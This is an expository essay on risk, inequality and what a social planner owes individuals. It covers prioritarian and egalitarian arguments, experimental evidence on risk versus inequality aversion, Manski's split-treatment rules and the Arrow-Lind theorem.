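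Parfit also shows that the shift cannot be about which outcomes are better. Suppose Jack's living to 90 instead of 70 would be better than his avoiding death at 60, but Jill's living to 90 instead of 70 would be worse than Jack's avoiding death at 60. Then the outcome in which Jack gets the extra twenty years would be better than the one in which Jill gets them, which cannot be right, because her life matters as much as his. The shift must therefore concern what we owe to people or the value of their prospects.

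This answer keeps separability across persons, because Jack's prospects have the same weight whatever Jill's are. But like the ex ante planner's view, it favors tossing a coin. Parfit accepts this. He thinks we should toss a coin if we can save only one of two people and have time to toss one.

### Competing claims

In *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* (2012), Otsuka distinguishes two objections to prioritarianism that the earlier article had treated as one. The first is that prioritarians ignore the justification we can give a person by appealing to that person's own prospects. The second is that they ignore the competing claims of different people.

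Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey sketch a view on which a person has a claim only if the choice affects their interests. The claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain, and the worse off they are compared with others whose interests conflict with theirs. When Albert faces both the possible gain and the possible loss, only he has a claim, which is naturally read as a claim to a good gamble. When Bob has the possible gain instead, Albert has a claim against running the risk, and this claim is stronger because he would be worse off than Bob in every state.

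The view does not imply that levelling down is in any way good. If Bob cannot be helped, he has no claim to have Albert kept at his level. But the view is incomplete. For example, it does not settle whether many small claims can outweigh one large one.

Parfit replies that prioritarians can also talk about claims. On his version, a person's claim is stronger the worse off that person is, and comparing two claims requires knowing only how well off each person is. We can compare Albert's claim with Bob's without Albert's claim depending on how well off Bob is, just as we can compare how hard two mountaineers find it to breathe without one's difficulty depending on the other's. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think that Albert's claim against Bob becomes stronger if Bob becomes better off and nothing else changes, whereas Parfit thinks it stays the same.

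In Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's version, a planner cannot evaluate a policy on its own, because the strength of a person's claim depends on who would gain or lose under the alternatives. Regret in decision theory is similar, since the regret of an action depends on what else the chooser could have done. But decision theory has no parallel to the conflict of interests between persons, because a state has no interests and nobody owes it a justification.

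In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve later concluded that egalitarianism and prioritarianism each have merits and shortcomings, but that egalitarian views better respect both the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons. The evidence from Albert and Bob supports the second claim only for egalitarian views that consider chances or claims, since those that consider only outcomes fail the same test as prioritarianism.

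### Many attitudes to risk, one attitude to distribution

Buchak's account of choice behind the veil of ignorance suggests another explanation of the shift. On this account, people can reasonably take many attitudes to their own risks, but the only correct attitude to distribution among persons is the one that matches the most cautious of these. Most people are less cautious than that, so they will accept more risk in their own lives than they should accept inequality in society.

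Suppose the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk is $r(p)=p^2$, which gives a weight of 3/4 to the worse-off half of a group and 1/4 to the better-off half. In the medical example, the treatment for the very severe impairment is then worth 0.5 for the group and the treatment for the slight one 0.4. The single patient, who weights the two possible outcomes equally, values both treatments at 0.6. If we know the patient's attitude to risk, we should defer to it, so the stranger may be indifferent between the treatments for the patient but not for the group.

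Buchak's explanation differs from Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's when we know nothing about the person's attitude to risk. Albert is a child, so under Buchak's rule for strangers we should be cautious on his behalf. If he alone faces the possible gain and loss, doing nothing is worth 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.775 to him under the cautious attitude, less than the 0.8 he gets if the stranger intervenes. The stranger should therefore intervene even if Bob does not exist. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's explanation depends on both futures being Albert's, while Buchak's depends on whether he has an attitude to risk that we can respect.

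Weithman points out that Buchak still extends a principle of choice for one person to a whole society, as the utilitarians whom Rawls criticised did. The restriction to reasonable attitudes is meant to prevent unacceptable results. It answers the objection that utilitarians give too little weight to the worst off, but not Rawls's deeper objection that the right principle for a thing depends on what kind of thing it is. Buchak gives society a different function from most individuals, but still derives it from a choice about one life.

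### Risks people accept and losses others impose

The employee who joins the start-up agrees to the risk, but the people in the bottom fifth under Policy X may not have agreed to anything. This difference in consent does not always coincide with the difference between states and persons.

| | One person faces both the gain and the loss | One person bears the loss and another gains |
|---|---|---|
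| The person who may lose agrees | An employee joins a start-up | A parent gives up a holiday to pay for a child's lessons |
| Someone else decides | A doctor treats an unconscious patient | A planner imposes Policy X |

Parfit considers a patient, Dick, who may become very severely disabled or only slightly disabled. A different treatment would help in each case. If Dick is unconscious, Parfit thinks his doctors should be cautious and choose the treatment for the more severe condition, even though the other has a slightly higher expected benefit. If Dick is awake and prefers the other treatment, Parfit thinks they should give him that one. His prospects are the same whether or not he is conscious, so the decision changes because he can speak for himself.

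Agmon and Hitchens (2019) use this point in *Prioritarianism* to defend prioritarians against Otsuka and Voorhoeve. Their example adapts one of Nagel's. A family can move to the city, where a disabled child would get better medical support, or to the country, where an able-bodied child would have a better life. The figures represent each child's welfare.

| | Disabled | Able-bodied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
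| City | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Country | 20 | 90 | 110 |

The columns may describe two siblings, or one child who has an even chance of being disabled. A prioritarian who gives enough weight to the worse off chooses the city in both cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think there is more reason to choose the country for the one child than for the siblings. Agmon and Hitchens agree that this may be so, but say that a prioritarian can also value autonomy. We can respect the one child's wish to take the risk, if the child has it, but two siblings with opposite interests have no single wish for us to respect.

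Respecting autonomy can mean following what people actually prefer, such as their choice of a romantic partner, even if we know someone else would suit them better. It can also mean following what they would prefer if they knew more. If someone wants to eat healthily but wrongly thinks sugary cereal is healthy, we respect their values by serving them oatmeal instead.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to exclude this explanation by supposing that the child is too young to have well-informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens reply that the welfare figures then can't be based on the child's preferences either. The figures would have to come from a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them, and many prioritarians do not accept such a list. Sight is a difficult example for this reply, because almost any theory of welfare implies that a child is better off seeing than blind. But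 the stranger also needs to know how large Albert's possible gain is compared with his possible loss, which is harder to settle without knowing what he would care about.

Consent therefore explains part of the shift but probably not all of it. Even if Albert is too young to have an opinion, a guardian can choose a gamble because it is good for him, but a gamble in which only Bob can win is not good for Albert. The distributions that choosers and planners compare also do not show whether anyone consented. The same chances of the same outcomes may be acceptable if a person chose them but objectionable if someone else imposed them, whatever function we use to rank the results.

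A planner can seldom get consent the way a doctor can. Under Policy X, the people in the bottom fifth would have to agree, and once they know who they are, they have nothing to gain by agreeing. They could still agree for the sake of others, as the parent does, and Buchak allows people to give up their claims in this way. But the decision is theirs, and a rise in the average does not entitle the planner to make it for them.

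## Do people treat risk and inequality alike in experiments?

A person who ranks societies purely as gambles over which member they would be should be exactly as averse to inequality as to risk. The start-up job and Policy X offer such a person the same chances of the same outcomes, so if they turn down the job, they should also reject the policy. Buchak expects most people to be more averse to inequality than to risk, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve's medical cases suggest the same.

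Choices among societies behind a veil of ignorance cannot show on their own whether people treat risk and inequality alike, because the more equal society is also the safer gamble. Hörisch (2007), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, points out that earlier experimenters had to assume their participants were risk-neutral to interpret such choices as a dislike of inequality. Researchers have separated the two motives either by showing the same people the same payoffs twice, once as a private gamble and once as a society, or by keeping everyone's private gamble fixed and changing only how people's outcomes are linked.

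### A survey with matched gambles and policies

Crispin Cooper, Ana Fredrich, Tommaso Reggiani and Wouter Poortinga took the first approach in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*. They surveyed 300 people in April 2025, with quotas that matched the UK population by age, sex and party support. Participants read about five imaginary lives. Person A loves a well-paid job, spends a lot of time with family and friends, and plays sport almost every day. Person E cannot work, struggles to pay the bills and always feels lonely. Participants rated how satisfied each person would be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

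In the personal questions, participants made a medical decision, such as choosing between life B for certain and a gamble that would lead to either A or C. In the policy questions, they chose as policymakers between giving everyone B and giving some people A and others C. Participants were told that the policy would affect them too, but not which group they would be in. The chance of the worse life, or the share of people who would get it, started at 1 in 2. Anyone who refused the gamble or the unequal policy then saw 1 in 5, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to 1 in a million.

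Suppose a participant is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with probability $p$ of C. Under expected utility, $p$ times the loss from B to C must equal $1-p$ times the gain from B to A. The measure of aversion is the ratio of loss to gain:

$$\lambda=\frac{U_B-U_C}{U_A-U_B}=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

A ratio of 1 means neutrality, and a higher ratio means aversion. Cooper and colleagues placed the point of indifference halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the last odds a participant refused and the first they accepted. Someone who refused 1 in 2 but accepted 1 in 5 therefore gets $p\approx0.32$ and a ratio of 2.2. Someone who refused 1 in 5 but accepted 1 in 10 gets a ratio of 6.1.

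Excluding gambles in which people could die, 79 percent of participants were averse to personal risk and 87 percent to inequality. The median participant's average ratio across gambles was 2.2 for personal choices and 4.0 for policies. In each gamble between two living states, the medians were 2.2 and 6.1. The typical participant would thus accept a 1 in 5 chance of a worse life but reject a policy that gave that life to 1 person in 5. When the worse outcome was death, the medians were 2.2 for personal choices and 30.6 for policies.

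Cooper and colleagues describe 73 percent of participants as more averse to inequality than to risk, but the column heading in their results is "at least as" averse, so the figure may include people whose two ratios were equal. Such ties would be common because everyone answered using the same short list of odds. The two attitudes were still correlated (0.62).

Neither attitude was related to politics, which the survey measured by party support and five questions on economic and social views. The correlation between the political scale and inequality aversion was −0.05. With about 270 usable answers, that rules out a strong link but not a weak one.

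#### From choices to a national figure

Cooper and colleagues then used these choices to evaluate the UK's actual distribution of life satisfaction, which has a mean of 7.45. They calculated its equally-distributed equivalent in life satisfaction instead of income.

| Choices used | Equivalent from average utility | Equivalent from the median utility curve |
|---|---|---|
| Personal risk | 6.99 | 6.80 |
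| Policy | 6.53 | 5.69 |

For the first column, they gave every participant's utilities the same variance before averaging, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recommend. On this measure, attitudes to risk justify giving up 0.46 points of average satisfaction for complete equality, and attitudes to inequality justify giving up twice as much, 0.92 points. The second column gives the lowest levels that half the participants would consider better than the actual distribution. This method ignores how strongly people feel, and with the policy choices it justifies giving up 1.76 points for complete equality.

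#### How much the design explains

The personal questions always came first, because people in a pilot found them easier. Participants had therefore had practice by the time they reached the policy questions, and they may have tried to make their later answers match their earlier ones, or differ from them. The scenarios in the two blocks also differed. A patient who accepts a risky treatment is taking a chance, whereas a policymaker who rejects equal outcomes is deciding that some people will do worse. A gap between the answers could come from the scenarios as well as from the difference between risk and inequality.

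The steps between the odds were also coarse. Anyone who turned down an even chance, however narrowly, and then accepted 1 in 5 gets a ratio of 2.2, so the method cannot distinguish slight from moderate aversion. This makes the median of 2.2 for personal risk hard to interpret.

People also tend to treat a tiny probability as if it were much larger, and someone who does this will refuse good gambles even without being cautious about the outcomes themselves. Cooper and colleagues recalculated their results with a formula from an earlier experiment, under which a typical person would treat one in a million as about 0.002. The reductions from the mean of 7.45, originally 0.46 to 1.76 points, fell to between 0.30 and 0.74. Using the weights of the most extreme participant in that experiment, they were at most 0.36. Participants still tended to be more averse to inequality than to risk, but the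 size of the effect is uncertain because nobody had measured how people weigh probabilities below 1 in 100.

The same correction may not be appropriate for both blocks. A patient who exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk is making a mistake. But in a country of 60 million, a policy that harms one person in a million is certain to harm 60 people, and giving them a lot of weight may be a moral view rather than a misjudged probability. Still, there is some evidence that errors like the patient's carry over to choices about distributions. *Biases in choices about fairness*, a psychological study, varied the share of people who gained or lost from a distribution and found biases like those in risky choice, such as the special weight people give to outcomes that are certain.

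### Private gambles and small societies, with real money

Laboratory experiments have lower stakes but tighter control. In *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2022) gave 92 students at Xiamen University in China forty pairs of choices. In one pair, a student could choose amounts of 10 and 10, 5 and 30, 0 and 50, or anything in between. In the private version, a coin toss decided which of the two amounts the student received. In the other version, the student received one amount and another participant received the other, with a coin toss deciding who got which. The student's own chances were the same in both versions. Half the sessions began with each version, and the experimenters paid out one randomly selected choice.

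On average, the students gave 30.38 to the worse state in the private gambles and 30.26 to the poorer person in the two-person society, but individuals differed widely. Twenty-four students gave clearly more to the poorer person than to the worse state, and 17 gave clearly less because they preferred a larger total. The other 51 showed no clear difference, although some of them may have chosen erratically.

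Students' caution in the private gambles did not predict which group they fell into. Heufer and colleagues describe this result as unexpected in the version they published in 2025, but it is compatible with the correlation of 0.62 in the UK survey. If a person's choice for society starts from their caution about private risk and then moves up or down with a separate taste for equality, their private and social choices will be correlated even though the gap between them is unrelated to private caution.

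An average can therefore suggest that people treat risk and inequality alike when many individuals do not. In *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, Frignani and Ponti (2012) concluded that risk aversion alone was enough to explain choices behind the veil. But they had some participants choose among private gambles and others among societies, so they could not compare the two attitudes within one person. Heufer and colleagues made that comparison and found that the two attitudes matched on average but differed in many individuals.

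Hörisch had also compared choices within persons, in an experiment with 167 students in Mannheim in 2005. Each student divided 12 units between two positions, losing one unit for every two moved from the first position to the second. The options ran from 12 and 0 to 0 and 6, with an equal split at 4 and 4. All the students made this choice as a private gamble, and 131 also made it with another student in the second position. Most men chose as if the other person made no difference. Women chose more equal divisions when the other person was there. Only 40 women took part in the two-person version, and the experiment used a single rate of loss, so the difference between the sexes needs more evidence.

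Only a minority of the students in Hörisch's experiment chose the equal split that maximin recommends. She adds that they need not be infinitely risk-averse, because moderate risk aversion combined with a preference for equality can lead to the same choice. This weakens the familiar objection to Rawls that only someone absurdly risk-averse would choose his principle behind the veil of ignorance.

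### Two kinds of inequality aversion

*Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman, 2005) reports an experiment in which people chose between lotteries and between imagined societies. Their median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. Someone this risk-averse would exchange equal chances of 10, 20, 30 and 40, which average 25, for a sure amount between about 17 and 19. Most participants were also willing to pay to live in a more equal society.

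That willingness differs from the inequality aversion of Atkinson's planner because it belongs to an individual who finds an unequal society a worse place to live, as they might a polluted one. A planner who adds up utilities would then favour equality for the sake of the people who enjoy it, without giving anyone extra weight. In the model, a rise in a very rich person's income can even reduce social welfare because of its effect on everybody else.

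Carlsson and colleagues found that left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality, whereas the UK survey showed no connection with politics. Cooper and colleagues suggest that questions about life satisfaction, unlike questions about income, do not make people think of their economic ideology or their own place in the distribution. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two studies also differ in country, date and method.

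According to Buchak, the health economist Eric Nord found in 1993 that participants gave the interests of the worst-off patients about five times as much weight as those of the best-off, as rank weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 would. Most participants were much less cautious about their own health. Buchak adds that the experimenters measured attitudes to risk by assuming that people maximise expected utility, and treated departures from it as mistakes, so the exact size of the difference is unclear.

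### When everyone's own risk stays the same

The second approach holds each person's own risk constant. Kroll and Davidovitz (1999), in *Choices in Egalitarian Distribution*, studied 211 eight-year-olds in Israel, about half of them from kibbutzim, communities that share income more or less equally. After a short task, the children chose whether one throw of the dice would decide the chocolate bar prize for the whole group or the experimenter would throw separately for each child. Either way, a child had an even chance of the larger prize, so a child who cared only about winning had no reason to prefer one method.

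When both methods offered the same prizes, 54 percent of the children chose the shared throw, 34 percent chose separate throws, and the rest did not mind. When the larger prize was 3 bars with the shared throw but 4 with separate throws, only 30 percent chose the shared throw. The lower prize cut average winnings by a fifth, and most children were unwilling to accept that loss for equality. Kibbutz and city children did not differ significantly. Kroll and Davidovitz did not ask whether the children disliked getting less than their friends or getting more, and either could explain the result. The result also appeared as *Inequality aversion versus risk aversion* (2003).

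Later work found that this preference depends on circumstances. In *Risk level and inequality preference* (Davidovitz 2008), participants chose separate gambles when the risk was low or medium and a shared one only when it was high. *ON THE ATTITUDE TOWARDS INEQUALITY* (Davidovitz and Kroll 2004), which again held risk constant, found aversion to inequality only among people with middle incomes.

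#### Choosing for other people

The children were choosing partly for themselves. Experimenters at Erasmus University Rotterdam instead had 55 students act as planners, choosing between ways of dividing money among ten others while their own payment stayed at €7.50. At the end of each session, one choice by one student determined what the others received. In the simplest set of questions, five arrangements gave each recipient an average of €7.50. The last column matches each arrangement to the nearest of the prospects for Ann and Bob.

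| Arrangement | What the ten people receive | Nearest prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | €10 or €5 each, with a separate draw for every person | a separate coin for each |
| Same for all | €7.50 each | a sure 0.5 each |
| Shared draw | €10 for everyone or €5 for everyone | Shared |
| Random half | €10 for five people picked at random, €5 for the rest | Toss |
| Fixed half | €10 for the five whose student numbers have the lowest digit sums, €5 for the rest | Fixed |

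The majority ranked the arrangements roughly in the order of the table. They had no clear preference between the first two, and they only slightly preferred giving everyone the same amount to the shared draw. The other steps in the ranking were statistically clear. The students therefore put Shared above Toss and Toss above Fixed, the order many philosophers and economists find natural. Their dislike of the fixed half supports Diamond's objection to Harsanyi, because the fixed half differs from the random half only in that personal characteristics determine in advance who gains.

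But the students also preferred separate draws to a shared draw, although separate draws usually leave some people with €10 and others with €5. A planner who uses Fleurbaey's expected equivalent would prefer the shared draw, as most of the children did. One explanation is that the students did not mind unequal results as long as everyone had the same chance. Another is that they were reluctant to let a single draw decide the total for the whole group.

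The choices alone don't show which attitudes the students hold, because two combinations fit the majority's ranking. The students may dislike unequal results and risk to the group's total but like risk to individuals, or they may like the first two and dislike the third. A statistical model that included all three factors favoured the second combination. When the model included only unequal results, the same students appeared to dislike them. An apparent aversion to inequality can therefore depend on which other factors the researcher includes.

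Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) later asked university students to judge risks to other people's health as impartial spectators. The students disliked unequal chances, and this dislike was unrelated to their aversion to risk. Evidence that they liked unequal results was much weaker, so this surprising preference has held up less well than the dislike of unequal chances.

### What attitudes can tell a planner

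Across the experiments, people vary widely, few behave like Rawls's cautious representatives, and knowing how someone handles private risk is not enough to predict how they would distribute benefits. The results differ on whether the average person is more averse to inequality than to risk. This was true in the UK survey and in Nord's health study, which asked about whole lives or serious illness, but not in the paid choices with a single partner and modest sums. The decision maker's role also matters. Heufer and colleagues describe two experiments by Stefan Traub and others in which people chose more equal distributions, on average, as outside planners than as members of the society. In an experiment by Hong and colleagues, about 60 percent of outside planners leaned towards a larger total.

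One explanation for the gap in the UK survey is that people are more cautious with other people's lives than with their own. Cooper and colleagues suggest that participants may have been unsure what others would want, which is also Buchak's reason for caution on behalf of strangers. Laboratory evidence gives limited support to the idea that people are more cautious for others. Heufer and colleagues report that, when only gains are possible and both people get the same result, most studies find that people are no more cautious when choosing a gamble for themselves and someone else than when choosing for themselves alone.

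Buchak argues that the gap between people's attitudes to risk and to inequality supports a rule that treats the worst off with the most cautious reasonable attitude, because the rule reproduces judgements that people make. These judgements are reasonable evidence if they are considered and stable, but weaker evidence if they change when the experimenter replaces a policy with a two-person game, or a few patients with a whole population. A utilitarian could also accept every result and reply that people are mistaken about inequality, just as some are mistaken about small probabilities.

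The majority's attitudes also don't settle what the planner owes everyone else. In the Xiamen experiment, a rule based on the average would have suited neither the 24 students who leaned towards equality nor the 17 who leaned towards the larger total. People who dislike risk may reasonably want protection for themselves without thinking that others must pay for it. Cooper and colleagues add that some rights should hold whatever the utilities are.

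These results matter for economists, who often infer a planner's inequality aversion $\varepsilon$ from how people insure themselves or choose among lotteries. This is legitimate for a planner who has already decided, for moral reasons, to treat society as a gamble over who to be, but it does not show how much inequality the public will accept. The UK survey measured attitudes to both risk and inequality, but a government that wants to publish a single national figure must still decide which attitude is relevant, whether to correct it for misjudged odds, and how to combine the views of people who disagree.

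## What changes when a planner can split a population or change its size?

The participants in these experiments ranked given distributions for a fixed number of people. In practice, a health service can give different treatments to patients who look alike, a government can share one loss among millions of taxpayers, and some policies affect how many people there will be. A person choosing under uncertainty cannot do any of this with states. For example, someone who does not know whether it will rain has to choose the same action for both kinds of weather.

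### Giving similar people different treatments

Suppose a health service knows that its established treatment, A, cures half of all patients, and it also has a new treatment, B. In a study of similar patients, 30 percent received B and two thirds of those recovered, but nobody recorded why they got B. The cure rate if everybody received B could be anywhere from 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, if B would cure none of the other patients, to 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, if it would cure all of them. Economists call this partial identification because the data only narrow the rate to a range. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski argues that policy makers should work with the whole range instead of accepting one value in it as the truth.

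If the service treats everyone alike, it risks a regret of 0.4 with A, because B might have cured 0.9 instead of 0.5, and a regret of 0.3 with B, which might cure only 0.2. The minimax-regret rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is B. But the service can also give B to a share $\delta$ of patients, picked at random, and A to the rest. Its regret is then $0.4(1-\delta)$ if B turns out as well as it could, and $0.3\delta$ if B turns out as badly as it could. As $\delta$ grows, the first figure falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

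$$0.4(1-\delta)=0.3\,\delta,\qquad \delta=\tfrac47,\qquad \text{regret}=0.3\times\tfrac47\approx0.17.$$

| Share given B | Cure rate if B is at its best | Cure rate if B is at its worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4/7 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| all | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

If the service is unsure about A as well, and knows only that the two cure rates lie between lower limits $L$ and upper limits $U$, the share that should get B is

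$$\delta=\frac{U_B-L_A}{(U_B-L_A)+(U_A-L_B)}.$$

Other rules do not recommend a split here. Maximin gives everyone A, whose cure rate cannot fall below 0.5. If 0.9 and 0.2 are the only possible rates for B, a planner who maximises the expected cure rate gives everyone B when the chance of 0.9 is above 3/7, and A otherwise. Manski (2005) proves in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* that with two treatments, either of which might be better, minimax regret always calls for a split. With a third treatment it may not. For example, if treatment C were certain to match the 4/7 split, giving everyone C would be just as good.

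Manski sees a political advantage in the rule, because people who disagree about probabilities may still agree on what is possible. The drawback is that the rule does not use evidence about probabilities, so the service gives B to 4/7 of patients whether the chance of the 0.9 rate is 1 percent or 99 percent.

### Why one patient cannot split

A doctor with one patient has to choose A or B. The patient could leave the choice to a random draw with a 4/7 chance of B. This would lower the largest expected regret to 0.17, but the patient would still get only one treatment and might miss out on the other's full advantage. The same is true of each patient in the split population, so a split limits how badly the average can turn out but not how badly any one patient can do.

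Manski's imaginary disease, x-pox, shows how a planner who can split a population may choose differently from patients who decide for themselves. The disease kills everyone who does not get the one treatment that works. There are two candidates, and researchers think the chance that the second is the right one is 0.7. Patients who decide for themselves will all take the second treatment, so there is a 0.3 chance that everybody dies. A planner who maximises the expected survival rate also gives everyone the second treatment. A planner who maximises the expected logarithm of the survival rate gives the second treatment to 70 percent and the first to 30 percent, so some patients are certain to survive.

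Under that split, each person's chance of survival falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Every patient has a selfish reason to object, and the planner can answer only that it would be far worse for everyone to die than for some to die. This planner overrules unanimous preferences, like the ex post planner who avoids inequality by refusing a coin toss that both people want. But here the aim is to avoid the risk that everyone dies, and the planner accepts certain inequality to do so.

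### Learning from the split

A planner who randomly assigns a population to two treatments can use the results to treat the next group, whereas treating one patient with A doesn't show what B would have done. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) considers a summer course that prepares pupils for high school. Without the course, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades. With it, the average could at first be anything from 0 to 4, so a planner using minimax regret sends (4 − 2.7)/4 = 32.5 percent of pupils. A year later, 90 percent of those pupils have completed their first grade, so the average with the course must be between 0.9 and 3.9, and the planner repeats the calculation for the next intake.

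| Years of results | Possible average with the course | Share of new pupils sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1 |

The planner asks nobody to sacrifice anything for later pupils, because each intake gets the split that minimises the largest possible regret for that intake. An ordinary drug trial, by contrast, may give a new drug to two or three thousand people when hundreds of thousands have the disease. The method assumes that later pupils will respond to the course as earlier ones did.

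Splitting fails when one person's treatment affects everyone else. A government could set different emission rules for different firms, but all the firms share one climate. The planner is then in the same position as a single patient, and has to find one policy that does reasonably well under every credible climate model.

### The objection that equals deserve equal treatment

Dividing savings between shares and bonds is uncontroversial, but in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, Manski reports that proposals to divide people between treatments are controversial because they seem to violate the principle of treating equals equally. He replies that a random split treats people equally ex ante, since everyone has the same chance of getting a given treatment, though not ex post. Democracies have accepted equal chances in jury service, random tax audits and the draft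 lottery for the Vietnam War, but they expect two people with the same income and deductions to pay the same tax. Doctors accept equal chances in clinical trials, as long as nobody knows which treatment is better.

States have no claim to equal treatment, but patients who receive A and later learn that B was better can ask why they were not given B. "You had the same chance as everyone else" is a fair answer if the planner did not know which was better, and a poor one if good evidence was available. In the health service example, insisting on the same treatment for everyone raises the largest regret from 0.17 to 0.30.

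### Regret as something to share out

*Leave No One Undermined* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2026) justifies splits in a different way, which applies even when the planner knows exactly what a treatment does. Its example is a trial of a mentoring programme for disadvantaged adolescents in Germany. Participants of lower social and economic status gained from mentoring, while those of higher status lost, perhaps because it replaced time with parents or other useful activities. Suppose a planner cannot take status into account, for legal reasons or because it is too costly to measure. The average effect is positive, so a planner who maximises average welfare mentors everyone.

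Kitagawa and colleagues instead raise each group's regret to a power $\alpha$ and minimise the average. When $\alpha$ is above 1, large regrets get more than proportional weight, just as low incomes get extra weight in Atkinson's index, so the planner prefers more evenly spread regrets.

| Share mentored | Regret, lower status | Regret, higher status | Average regret | Best choice when $\alpha$ is |
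|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 88 percent | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 82 percent | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 3 |

The two groups here correspond to the two possible states in the health service case. As $\alpha$ rises without limit, the best share approaches the point where the regrets are equal, about 75 percent with these figures, and the rule becomes minimax regret across groups.

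I doubt that people who dislike inequality have this in mind. Moving from 100 to 88 percent raises average regret, and the adolescents who benefit are the ones of higher status. If the lower-status group also has worse prospects, a planner who applied Atkinson's index to welfare itself could well mentor everyone. Kitagawa and colleagues accept that equality of regret and equality of welfare can conflict, and recommend their rule for planners who mainly want to help each group reach its potential and avoid hurting any group badly. The regret of 0.08 is also an average over the lower-status group, in which the 12 percent who miss out lose the whole benefit, about 0.67 each, and the rest lose nothing.

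### Sharing one risk among many people

Private investors value an investment less if it is risky. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government can often ignore the risk.

Suppose a project is equally likely to gain or lose £10,000, and everyone has an income of £50,000 and logarithmic utility. One person bearing the whole risk would pay £1,010 to avoid it. If ten people share the risk equally, each stands to gain or lose £1,000 and would pay only about £10 to avoid it.

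| People sharing | Gain or loss for each | Cost of the risk to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10,000 | £1,010 | £1,010 |
| 10 | £1,000 | £10 | £100 |
| 100 | £100 | 10p | £10 |
| 1,000 | £10 | 0.1p | £1 |

For small stakes, the cost of a risk grows with the square of the stake. If $N$ people share a risk equally, each bears $1/N$ of it at about $1/N^2$ of the cost, so the total is about $N\times 1/N^2=1/N$ of the cost to one person bearing it alone. With millions of taxpayers, the total is almost zero, and the government can judge a public project by its expected net benefit. Gallagher and Snow, in *Evaluating uncertain public projects*, call the fall in the total the more decisive step. A tiny cost to each person would not be enough, since a million tiny costs can add up to a large one.

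The Arrow-Lind result holds even for a single project, because it depends on spreading the risk among many people and not on having many projects whose gains and losses cancel out. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes Arrow and Lind's statement that spreading the risk is what matters. Dividing a loss among a thousand people makes it smaller for each, but a chooser cannot reduce a loss by dividing a state into a thousand smaller ones, because the loss in each is as large as before.

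#### When spreading fails

Spreading a project's risk over many people makes it negligible only if the project's returns are independent of people's other income. Suppose everyone's income is equally likely to be £60,000 or £40,000, and the project gains £10,000 when incomes are high and loses £10,000 when they are low. It takes money from people when they can least afford it. If ten people share the project, the certainty equivalents of their incomes fall by about £2,150 in total. If a thousand share it, the total fall is still about £2,040, and adding more people hardly reduces it. A project that pays when incomes are low works as insurance, so it is worth about £2,040 more than its expected benefit.

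Arrow and Lind assumed independence. In their model, as the textbook chapter *The Arrow-Lind Theorem* explains, the government pays all the costs, collects all the benefits and distributes the net result in equal, untaxed sums. In *A note on the Arrow-Lind theorem* (1977), Foldes and Rees object that many real projects have further effects on the public finances. An irrigation scheme, for example, raises farmers' incomes, which the government then taxes. The farmers also bear much of the risk themselves, and adding taxpayers in the cities does not reduce that part of the risk. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* describes the theorem as extremely controversial and says it has played a crucial role in policy evaluation around the world.

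Each person's stake must also shrink as the population grows. A financial loss can meet this condition, but the risk of x-pox cannot, because a patient's danger is the same in a village as in a country of 60 million. A planner can therefore spread a financial loss until it hardly matters to anyone, but can divide a deadly risk only by assigning some people to one danger and others to another.

### Doubling a population

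Probabilities always add up to one. If the walker with the umbrella splits rain, which has probability 0.6, into morning rain and afternoon rain with probability 0.3 each, leaving the umbrella at home still has an expected utility of 0.3(0) + 0.3(0) + 0.4(10) = 4. In a town of ten people where six have utility 0 and four have utility 10, the average utility is 4 and the total is 40. If the town doubles in size and the proportions stay the same, the average is still 4 but the total is 80.

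A probability therefore corresponds to a person's share of the population, and nothing in individual choice under uncertainty corresponds to the number of people. Any rule that depends only on the distribution of utility, such as the average, a quantile or a rank-weighted average, gives the same result whatever the population size. Average and total utility can rank policies differently only when the policies lead to different numbers of people.

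Suppose that policy S leads to ten people with utility 5 each and policy L to twenty people with 3 each. S has the higher average, but L has the higher total, 60 to 50. A planner who uses the total needs a meaningful zero, which neither the chooser nor the averaging planner needs. If we subtract 2 from every utility, S still has the higher average, but the totals become 30 and 20 and their ranking reverses. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility has an arbitrary zero point, so preferences among gambles cannot determine where zero lies. The planner has to decide what level of well-being makes a life neither worth adding nor worth preventing.

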